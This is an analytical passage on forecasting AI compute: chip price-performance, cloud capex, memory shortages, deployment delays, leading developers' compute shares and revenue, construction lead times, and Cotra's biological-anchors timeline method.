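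Part of the gap comes from differences in method. Epoch AI's long-run trend uses each chip's price at release and includes the server around it. The 49% figure uses only the chip's price and reflects the chips people bought, so measured performance per dollar rises quickly whenever buyers switch to a new generation. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, and the average dollar in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024.

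The faster rate fits the recent past better. The largest cloud companies increased their capex by about 70% in 2025. Combined with a 45% annual gain in compute per dollar, that implies 2.5-fold growth (1.70 × 1.45), which matches the annual growth in quarterly compute additions since 2024. For several years ahead, 30% is the safer assumption, because the 2023–2025 window ends just after a new generation of chips arrived. Growth may also pause between generations. In October 2026, Epoch AI saw signs of a slowdown that were not statistically significant, and noted that Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its next generation, Rubin, for the quarter ending in July.

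A billion dollars spent by Google buys more compute than a billion dollars spent by a company that uses only Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay roughly what their suppliers charge, without Nvidia's profit margin. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 gave 4.4 times as much, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI cautions that this comparison favors the in-house chips, since an outside customer would pay more for them.

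### When higher spending buys no extra chips

In October 2026 TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in cloud companies' capex for 2027 from 50% to 60%. On a 2026 total of $957 billion, the extra ten points come to about $96 billion, which would buy about 2.2 million more H100-equivalents at 2025 prices and with the same 70% and 65% shares as above. But according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, TrendForce attributed the revision mainly to more expensive servers, component shortages that push up quotes, and suppliers who want payment in advance, none of which adds chips. A forecaster who used the new growth rate but kept the old compute per dollar would wrongly count the 2.2 million as added computing power.

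Prepayments are a further problem because they move spending between years. A company that pays in 2027 for memory that arrives in 2028 has higher capex in 2027 and lower capex in 2028, but ends up with the same number of chips. Something similar may already be happening with hardware. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at IDC, found that buyers were securing components and finished systems further ahead to protect themselves from price rises, which they consider consistent with inventory buildup.

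Memory is the biggest source of price increases. TrendForce (2026) reported in August that contract prices for server DRAM, a server's ordinary working memory, rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise by about another 270% in 2026. The two increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive as it was in mid-2025. AI chips also use a faster kind, high-bandwidth memory, which made up 63% of their component costs by May 2026.

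TrendForce also forecast that memory would take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027 while total capex grew by 50%. The 68% is hard to believe because it would be about $1 trillion of a $1.5 trillion total, as much as TrendForce expects for the world's entire server market that year. Memory's share will probably rise, but the 68% figure is too doubtful to use in calculating how many chips companies will buy.

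Server shipments are a better guide to computing power than spending alone. IDC expects server revenue to rise 54% in 2026 but shipments to rise only about 12%, implying 37% more revenue per server. Some of that increase is inflation and some is better hardware, and forecasters have to separate the two. For AI servers in 2027, TrendForce's forecasts imply 41% more revenue per server. Performance per AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If AI servers improve at that rate in 2027, each dollar will buy only about 13% more compute (1.60 ÷ 1.41), well below the usual 30%. This estimate is crude because the number of chips in a server varies, but it suggests using a lower rate for the next year or so.

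Dell is an exception to this pattern. Its revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, which the company said was mainly because it sold more of them and partly because prices rose.

### Chips that are not yet running, and chips that no longer are

Epoch AI counts chips as they are sold, so its totals include some that are still in transit, in storage or waiting for power. It usually estimates the delay between sale and use at half a quarter to two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Technical problems can lengthen the delay across the industry, as in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months.

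If the total number of chips sold grows by a factor of *g* each year and each chip starts running *d* years after it is sold, the share running is *g*^(−*d*). When the total triples every year, 76% are running with a delay of one quarter and 58% with a delay of two. This is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 69% of Google's AI chips and 74% of Meta's were in use at the end of 2025. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, the same delays leave 90% and 82% running. So when purchases slow, operating compute slows a little later, because chips that companies have already bought continue to come online.

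An average delay can mislead when some buyers start using chips much faster than others. Epoch AI gives an example in which two-thirds of chips wait a full year and the rest start immediately. If cumulative sales triple each year, 56% of all chips sold would be running, but a forecaster who assumed that every chip waited a year would estimate 33%.

Retiring old chips has had very little effect on total computing power so far. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, because the last two years of sales make up most of the total. When the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old are about 4% of it. Developers have typically stopped training leading models on a chip 3.9 years after its release, but the chip keeps working after that. An owner has little reason to switch off an old chip that still earns more than its electricity costs, unless a newer one needs its space and power.

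### What happens when spending is flat

Suppose the stock of compute is 100 after tripling in a year, so 67 of the 100 are new. Suppose also that from then on companies spend the same amount every year, a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, and nobody retires any chips.

| Year | Compute added | Stock at end of year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 100 | 3.0× |
| 1 | 87 | 187 | 1.9× |
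| 2 | 113 | 299 | 1.6× |
| 3 | 146 | 446 | 1.5× |
| 4 | 190 | 636 | 1.4× |
| 5 | 248 | 884 | 1.4× |

After three years, the stock of compute is about 4.5 times its starting size, compared with 27 times if it had continued to triple each year. Most of the slowdown comes in the first year, when annual growth drops from 3-fold to 1.9-fold. Growth then falls more gradually toward 1.3-fold, the rate at which chips improve.

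An error in price-performance matters less here than an error about whether spending keeps growing. If chip price-performance stopped improving, the same spending would bring the stock to 300 after three years instead of 446. If it improved 49% a year, the stock would reach 568. Both figures are much closer to 446 than to the 2,700 that continued tripling would give.

Retirement matters in this case. If chips last four years, owners switch off the large purchases of year 0 in year 4, when they are still a noticeable part of the stock. Growth that year is 1.3-fold instead of 1.4-fold, and it stays at 1.3-fold. A forecaster who expects spending to level off should include retirements, even though Epoch AI can reasonably ignore them for 2025.

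### From the world's chips to the leading developers'

The formula gives the world's total compute, so the forecaster then needs the leading developers' share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers, including OpenAI, together had less than half.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave more careful estimates in September. The figures for 2024 come from the same model and are less certain, especially for Google and Meta. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

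| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39M | 1.74M (1.25–2.19M) | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42M | 1.58M (1.01–2.55M) | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21M | 1.19M (0.84–1.72M) | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25M | 1.00M (0.61–1.64M) | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20M | 0.62M (0.55–0.70M) | 3.0× |
| Total | 1.47M | 6.13M | 4.2× |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's compute if chips take one quarter to start running and 51% if they take two. The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be less than half.

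These estimates cover the computing power each developer uses, regardless of who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI divided that power among the Nvidia chips on sale when OpenAI was expanding. If OpenAI's figure is for the whole facility, including cooling, its compute would be up to 30% lower than estimated. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

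It is uncertain which parts of Google use its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.4 million were running. Half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Epoch AI calls its guess for Meta "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would support its core business, such as recommending posts and advertisements, but shifted toward frontier AI later in the year.

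If a developer rents its compute, its number of H100-equivalents is its yearly spending rate divided by the cost of renting one for a year, which is the hourly price times 8,760 hours. Epoch AI used this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 at about 209,000 H100-equivalents, from spending of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour.

Rental prices can change faster than chip prices. On long contracts signed in 2025, large customers paid about $1.20 to $1.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, presumably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. If that price covers only the chips, a dollar bought about a third as much computing power as it would have a year earlier. Anthropic is also renting from SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's spending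 on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025, but its compute has probably grown less than its spending.

OpenAI is more protected from price increases if most of its contracts are several years old. Its planned $50 billion for 2026 would pay for an average of 3.8 million H100-equivalents over the year at $1.50 an hour each, or 2.9 million if prices were 30% higher.

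### Headroom

The five developers' compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold, so their share must have risen. Assuming a one-quarter delay before chips start running, it went from about 27% to about 38%. The developers were able to outgrow the industry because they took a larger share of its output. Epoch AI calls the part of the world's compute that they do not yet use "headroom".

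A group of companies cannot increase its compute faster than the world's indefinitely, because its share cannot exceed 100%. If the group starts with a share *s* and its compute grows by a factor *f* each year while the world's grows by *w*, its share after *t* years is *s* × (*f* ÷ *w*)^*t*. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% after five.

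The time available depends heavily on how fast the world's compute grows. If it grows 2.5-fold instead of threefold, the two companies reach 80% in three years. If five companies together start at 38% and the world's compute triples, they reach 80% in about two and a half years.

The headroom matters to a forecaster who expects spending to stall, because it delays the stall's effect on the best models. In the table below, the world's stock follows the flat-spending case, and the two leading companies start with 20 of the 100 and quadruple their compute whenever they can. At that pace they would need more than the whole world's stock in the second year, so the table caps their share at an arbitrary 60%.

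| Year | World stock | Leaders' share | Leaders' compute | Growth of leaders' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 20 | – |
| 1 | 187 | 43% | 80 | 4.0× |
| 2 | 299 | 60% | 180 | 2.2× |
| 3 | 446 | 60% | 267 | 1.5× |

In the first year, a forecaster looking only at the leaders would not see that spending had stopped growing. By the third year, the leaders' compute grows exactly as fast as the world's, so its growth depends on world spending and a forecaster can no longer treat the two separately. Whether spending could then grow fast enough to keep the leaders on their old trend depends on financing, power and chip supply.

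The leading developers probably will not absorb compute this smoothly. Long-term contracts already cover much of it, Google and Meta need their own chips for their other businesses, and other developers and open-weight models also have customers. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX moved compute from one leading developer to another, so it did not change the five companies' combined share. Such deals can still help two of the five pull ahead of the other three.

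Some forecasts already include a rise in the leading developers' share of AI compute. Dean assumed that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027, and that the largest two or three developers would have 15–20% of it. A forecaster who starts from Dean's numbers and then adds growth because that share has room to rise would count the rise twice.

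### Training, experiments and customers

Developers also use only part of their compute to train models. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half for serving customers, while research had taken a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for running its models, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from press reports, so about 60% went to research.

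The split of computing power between research and serving customers can change a forecast as much as price-performance does. Suppose a developer uses half its compute for research, and its total compute grows fourfold in a year. If the research share stays at 50%, research compute also grows fourfold. If customer demand pushes the share down to 35%, research compute grows only 2.8-fold. If the company turns customers away and raises the share to 65%, research compute grows 5.2-fold. Such increases can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

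Serving customers helps research indirectly because the revenue pays for more chips, but developers cannot always move compute between serving and research. For example, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers on compute that may have been up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI could not use those chips for experiments.

Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to the final training runs. Forecasters who want training compute in FLOP therefore also have to estimate the share that goes to a final run. An H100 performs at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁹ in a year. If real workloads reach a third of this peak, half of the result goes to research, and one final training run gets a tenth of that half, the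 run would use about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, between three and four times as much as Grok 4. The one-third and the one-tenth are only illustrative. If the run got a fifth of the research compute, it would be twice as large for the same spending.

A forecast that extrapolates from the size of training runs needs training compute, while one that models AI systems speeding up AI research also needs experiment compute. Research compute is becoming harder to separate from the compute used to serve customers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI researchers' usage of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month. The chips running those agents do the same work as the chips serving customers, but they are used for research, so a forecast should count them as experiment compute.

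## Testing whether the spending path can continue

A forecaster can put any spending path into the formula for compute, including one that nobody could pay for. Before relying on a path, it is worth checking how much of the world economy the path would use, how long construction would take, whether AI revenue could cover the cost, and whether suppliers could deliver the power, chips and memory.

### The share of world output

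Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock. For that stock to grow fourfold every year, companies must add four times as much compute each year as they did the year before. With chips improving 30% a year in compute per dollar, spending has to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1, every year.

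The table starts from $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027, which Epoch AI considers possible.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.1× | $1T | $3.1T | $9.5T | $29T |
| 3× | 2.3× | $1T | $2.3T | $5.3T | $12T |
| 2× | 1.5× | $1T | $1.5T | $2.4T | $3.6T |

Spending of $29 trillion in 2030 would be about a quarter of annual world output, or nearly all of US output. Even if chips improved faster, at 49% a year, the figure would still be $19 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that spending can grow this fast only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

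An economy has no fixed limit on how much it can invest in one technology, but the current share is already unusual. Goldman Sachs strategists calculated in September 2026 that, based on analysts' consensus forecasts, cloud companies' capex in 2027 would be a larger share of GDP than investment in any technology cycle since the railroad expansion of the late 19th century, according to a report in the Emirati newspaper البيان, *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026).

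Spending by the nine cloud companies is at most a few percent of world output on the low, central and high paths. The next table shows how much compute that spending would buy on each path if the world's total compute triples again in 2026, a dollar then buys 30% more compute each year, and nobody retires any chips.

| Path | Spending in 2030 | Share of today's world output | Compute stock, end of 2030 vs. end of 2026 | Average yearly growth |
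|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.5T | over 1% | 9× | 1.7× |
| Central | $2.5T | over 2% | 13× | 1.9× |
| High | $4.3T | about 4% | 18× | 2.1× |

Growing fourfold each year for four years would multiply the stock by 256. Even the high path falls short of that by a factor of 14, and raising the leading developers' share from about 40% to 80% would make up only a factor of two. None of these paths is therefore consistent with compute growing fourfold a year through 2030.

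### Lead times

Even if the economy can afford the spending, turning it into compute may take a long time. In a 2025 essay, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that lead times grow as a developer invests more, because each larger scale requires something that takes longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment by one developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30M | about 0 |
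| Buy chips | $30M to $1B | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3B | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10B to $30B | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory (fab) significantly | $30B | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge fab | $300B | 4–5 years |

Their rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors prefer to expand in steps and see what each one earns before deciding on the next, so longer lead times delay their decisions and slow growth.

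Edelman and Ho applied the rule to OpenAI, which then had perhaps $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, that would happen around 2035.

A delay of one year per tenfold increase adds up to five years, even though the whole increase is less than a hundredfold, because the delays accumulate. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of an order of magnitude, so each yearly step takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. If the first step takes one year, the next four take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years. After these five steps, which take 8.4 years in total, the cluster is worth about $770 billion. It needs almost another year to reach $1 trillion, which puts that date in late 2034, counting from mid-2025.

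The result is sensitive to the rule. Edelman and Ho thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, and the same calculation then gives early 2032. They also listed several reasons why the slowdown might be smaller than they predicted:

- Investors may not need to wait for a product to be on sale if better benchmarks let them predict its economic value.
- Companies can build faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and companies can apply for permits before they have the funding.
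- Robots and AI systems might speed up construction, though Edelman and Ho considered this very speculative.

They also noted that the rule applies to a developer's total compute, so developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share. That estimate dates from 2025, so the extra time is running out about now. On the other hand, they may have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train enough construction workers.

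OpenAI's growth does not appear to have slowed since then. At 2.2-fold growth, its compute bill would have reached about $37 billion in 2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion. Higher prices may explain part of the difference, but even if OpenAI paid 30% more for all its compute, the bill would be about $38 billion at the earlier prices, which matches the trend without any delay. OpenAI's data center capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI reported in May that outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would be growth of about 2.5 to 3 times or more.

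Individual sites have also moved faster than the essay assumed. Its example with the longest timeline was Meta's Hyperion, expected in late 2029 or 2030. Hyperion should now be running at large scale by January 2028, although the two dates may refer to different phases of the project.

This is evidence against the rule at the scale of tens of billions of dollars, but weak evidence about hundreds of billions. Developers avoided some of the waiting by renting data centers that other companies had already built or started, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, which gets harder as their share of the world's compute rises. The longest lead time in the table, for new fabs, has not yet had time to matter. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies slightly slower growth in capacity, around 2.5-fold a year if "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12. A reasonable forecaster might use the four-month version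 until about 2028 and the one-year version after that.

### Whether revenue can cover the spending

Building in stages makes sense when returns are uncertain. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and an investor who paid for it all at once could lose everything on a wrong guess. Paying in tenfold steps limits the loss to the latest step. Investors seem to think this way, although an immediate investment of $25 trillion is optimal in an economic model called GATE. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

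Companies have since committed money much further ahead than a pure wait-and-see strategy would allow. By September 2026 Anthropic had agreed to buy $518 billion of compute, most of which it cannot cancel, according to its prospectus (Dina, *'We must pay Google the difference'*, 2026). Six weeks later its total commitments were $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). About $71 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $452 billion before the end of 2030. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it does not use it.

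These contracts make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but they depend on the buyers having enough revenue to pay. Excluding the first 12 months, Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, which is more than its current revenue.

Goldman Sachs estimated that the five largest American cloud companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending. A simple depreciation calculation gives about the same figure. The five companies will have spent about $2.4 trillion from 2025 to 2027 if Goldman's 2027 forecast is right. Google depreciates servers over six years and data centers over 7 to 40 years. If all five companies split their spending as Google does, with 65% on servers and 35% on data centers, and the data centers are depreciated over 20 years, the yearly cost is about 12.6% of the original price, or $300 billion.

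Depreciation leaves out electricity, staff and the return that investors expect. The yearly cost of the typical one-gigawatt data center in the previous section is $8.5 billion, about 22% of its $38 billion up-front cost. At that rate, the five companies need about $540 billion a year.

Goldman's figure for strong returns is much higher, at about $1 trillion a year of spending by users on AI applications. Users pay this money to the companies that make applications and models, and only part of it reaches the owners of the data centers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the $300 billion.

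The run rate, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, is the most current measure of revenue growth at private companies. Anthropic's figures come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) for the end of 2025 and May, Epoch AI for March, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) for July, and EconoTimes for October. OpenAI's figures come from Edison for the spring, 凤凰网's *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026) for August, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) for the last two.

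| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9B | – |
| March or spring 2026 | $30B | over $25B |
| May 2026 | $47B | – |
| End of July or August 2026 | $65B | $40B |
| End of September 2026 | – | $50B |
| End of October 2026 | $81B | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | $50B |

Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months, but growth slowed. The run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, then grew about 25% in the three months to October, or about 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue for July to September was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its run rate then stayed flat for two months, and its fourth quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

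Even the faster-growing company's revenue is growing less than 3.1-fold a year, the rate at which spending would need to grow for compute to grow fourfold a year. But its revenue is growing faster than spending on any of the three paths, which matters more to a forecaster using one of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI together now have revenue of about $131 billion a year, but data center owners receive only part of this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in a quarter when its revenue was $17 billion, or a little under 60% of revenue. OpenAI had a third-quarter operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue just above $10 billion (GameBusiness.jp, *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of sales.

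Until now the large cloud companies have paid for AI infrastructure mostly from their own profits, and that source is nearly used up. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter.

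This allows a rough estimate of how much outside money they will need. Assuming the last quarter of 2025 was like the one before it, the four companies spent about $630 billion in those 12 months, so their operations brought in about $690 billion. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027 and their operations still bring in $690 billion, they will have to borrow or raise about $310 billion. If operating cash grows 20%, the gap will be about $170 billion.

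Investors have been willing to provide sums like these. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies also move part of the cost to partners. Meta is paying for only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready. A forecaster who counts only Meta's reported capex may miss some of this spending.

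Shareholders are less patient with the cloud companies. According to Chittum, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value the day after its October results, its worst trading day ever, and Amazon fell about 7%. Google's search business had also slowed and both companies had missed analysts' expectations, so spending was not the only reason. Microsoft rose about 4% after reporting 48% growth in its cloud business. Investors seem to be punishing spending that comes with weak results more than spending itself.

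### Power, chips and memory

A company can have the money for a data center and still be unable to buy what goes into it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues named data and energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. In September Goldman Sachs listed shortages of electricity, labor and memory chips, along with restrictions on building data centers.

**Memory is probably the tightest limit in late 2026.** The clearest sign is that server DRAM prices have risen roughly sixfold since mid-2025. The shortage mostly reduces how much compute each dollar buys. High prices give memory makers a strong reason to expand, so the shortage should ease, but new factories take years to build.

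Finished data centers are a close second, and late deliveries of them led Microsoft to cut its 2026 guidance. Such delays move compute into the following year without cancelling it.

**Power matters more later in the decade.** If a gigawatt costs $38 billion and 70% of capex goes to AI, the nine cloud companies would add about 18 gigawatts in 2026 and, on the central path, about 28 in 2027 and 46 in 2030. The central path would add about 150 gigawatts in total from 2027 through 2030, the low path about 105, and the high path about 205. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. The projected additions are probably too high because expensive memory raises the cost of a gigawatt, and some of the capacity will be outside the United States.

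According to Edelman and Ho, large American power plants of 0.1 to 1 gigawatt have historically taken two to six years to build. The central path would need the equivalent of at least 46 1-gigawatt plants in 2030 alone. That is hard but not obviously impossible, since developers are also building their own supply. Anthropic, for instance, plans gas-powered data centers.

**Chip factories set the limit around 2030.** Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, largely because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and building a new one takes four to five years. A fab commissioned today would reach volume production around 2031, so chips for 2030 must come from fabs that already exist or that companies have already started.

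Dean estimated in 2025 that suppliers could increase the computing power they sell by about 2.2-fold a year. On the central path, the amount of compute bought each year would grow about twofold in 2027, slowing to 1.4-fold a year by 2030. The high path would need growth of about 1.8-fold or more every year. Both paths fit within Dean's estimate if memory makers keep up, but fourfold annual growth would exceed it.

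### Whether AI could pay for its own growth

Optimists argue that these tests assume an ordinary economy. If AI systems can do much of the work that people do, their owners can charge for that work and reinvest the money. Economic growth would accelerate, and a level of AI spending, relative to output, that looks absurd today would look normal. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's revenue, which has grown faster than that of any other company its size. METR's finding that AI systems were already speeding up research inside Anthropic supports the argument, because faster research should lead to better models, which should be worth more to customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks the company's cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

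The argument works much better for the central path than for fourfold growth. For $29 trillion to be 5% of world output in 2030, world output would have to be about $580 trillion, nearly five times today's. Even very capable AI would probably not raise output that much in four years, because factories, power plants and fabs take time to build. AI can shorten those times only after companies have deployed it widely.

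The pessimistic argument is that revenue growth is already slowing while costs are fixed. On this view, companies build what they have contracted for, find that customers pay for only part of it, and hold spending roughly flat. Goldman Sachs expects growth in the cloud companies' capex to slow from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, when capex would reach $1.4 trillion. But forecasters have wrongly expected a slowdown before. For example, TrendForce's forecast for 2026 nearly doubled in a year.

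It should be possible to tell these cases apart by the end of 2028. On the central path, the nine companies would have spent about $3.4 trillion on AI since the start of 2025. Covering depreciation on that spending would take about $430 billion a year, and covering all costs would take about $770 billion a year.

| What to look at by the end of 2028 | AI pays for fourfold growth | AI pays for the central path | Spending levels off |
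|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of data center owners from AI | over $1.1T | $430B to $770B | under $400B |
| Spending in 2028 | about $3T | about $2T | $1.5T or less |
| World economic growth | several times the usual 3% | near 3% | near 3% |
| New fabs under construction | many times as many as now | somewhat more than now | few beyond those already planned |

Revenue is the most useful of these because new figures appear every quarter. If OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue to about $400 billion by the end of 2028 and paid 60% of it to data center owners, those owners would receive $240 billion, more than half of what they need to cover depreciation on the central path. Tripling by then would take growth of about 75% a year, well below Anthropic's current rate. If OpenAI's revenue is still flat in mid-2027 and Anthropic's growth has fallen below 50% a year, a forecaster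 should move most of the weight to the low path without waiting for companies to announce cuts.

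## Deriving a date from an estimate of the compute required

The oldest way to get a date from a spending path is to compare the effective compute needed to train an AI system with a given capability (the requirement) with the effective compute a developer can afford in a given year (the budget). The budget is spending multiplied by price-performance and by the gain from better algorithms. The forecast date is the year in which the budget first exceeds the requirement.

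### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known forecast of this kind. It is about transformative AI, which Cotra pictured as a single model that people would run in many copies.

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra estimated the compute required from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible. It is hard to decide how much computation went into "training" a brain. Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking bioanchors*, lists six possible answers, called anchors, and the weight Cotra gave each.

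| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs up to 17 minutes of experience to judge a change | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days of experience | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
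| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years of experience | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher than all the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a model takes as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up. This gives about 10²⁷ FLOP, which Cotra raised to 10²⁸, partly because the things engineers build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

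The three neural network anchors together receive most of the probability weight. They differ in how much experience is needed to tell whether a small change to a model improved it. For a model that predicts the next word, this is clear almost immediately, whereas for one that learns to run a company it might take months. This amount of experience is called the effective horizon length, and Cotra considered it the largest uncertainty in the report.

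Cotra estimated each year's compute budget by assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million, and that spending follows the path described earlier, up to 1% of GDP. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the weighted share of the requirement estimates that the year's budget covers. That probability is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

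In *Draft report on AI timelines*, which announced the report, Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux". According to notes that Hadshar compiled, Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress and thought the hardware price forecasts were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken". Cotra also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early years, because it ignores obstacles such as regulation, and too low for later years, because researchers will probably find other routes to transformative AI.

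### What ten times the money is worth

A worked example shows how spending affects the date. Suppose the requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives Cotra's revised estimate that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they would be four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020. The budget is then:

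> $1 billion × 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar × 4 = 1.5 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP in 2025

Each year, spending grows 1.41-fold, and price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each grow 1.32-fold, so the effective compute budget grows 2.46-fold. The requirement is about two million times the 2025 budget, so at that rate the budget reaches it in 16 years, in 2041. If the developer had a tenth of the money in every year, it would reach the requirement 2.6 years later (ln 10 ÷ ln 2.46).

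| Largest training run in 2025 | Crossing date, no limit on spending | Crossing date, spending limited to 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | late 2043 | late 2043 |
| $1 billion | early 2041 | early 2041 |
| $10 billion | mid-2038 | mid-2040 |

The gain in the last row is much smaller once the limit applies, because a developer who starts at $10 billion reaches 1% of GDP around 2035 and can then increase spending only as fast as the economy grows. Higher initial spending mostly makes a developer reach the limit sooner.

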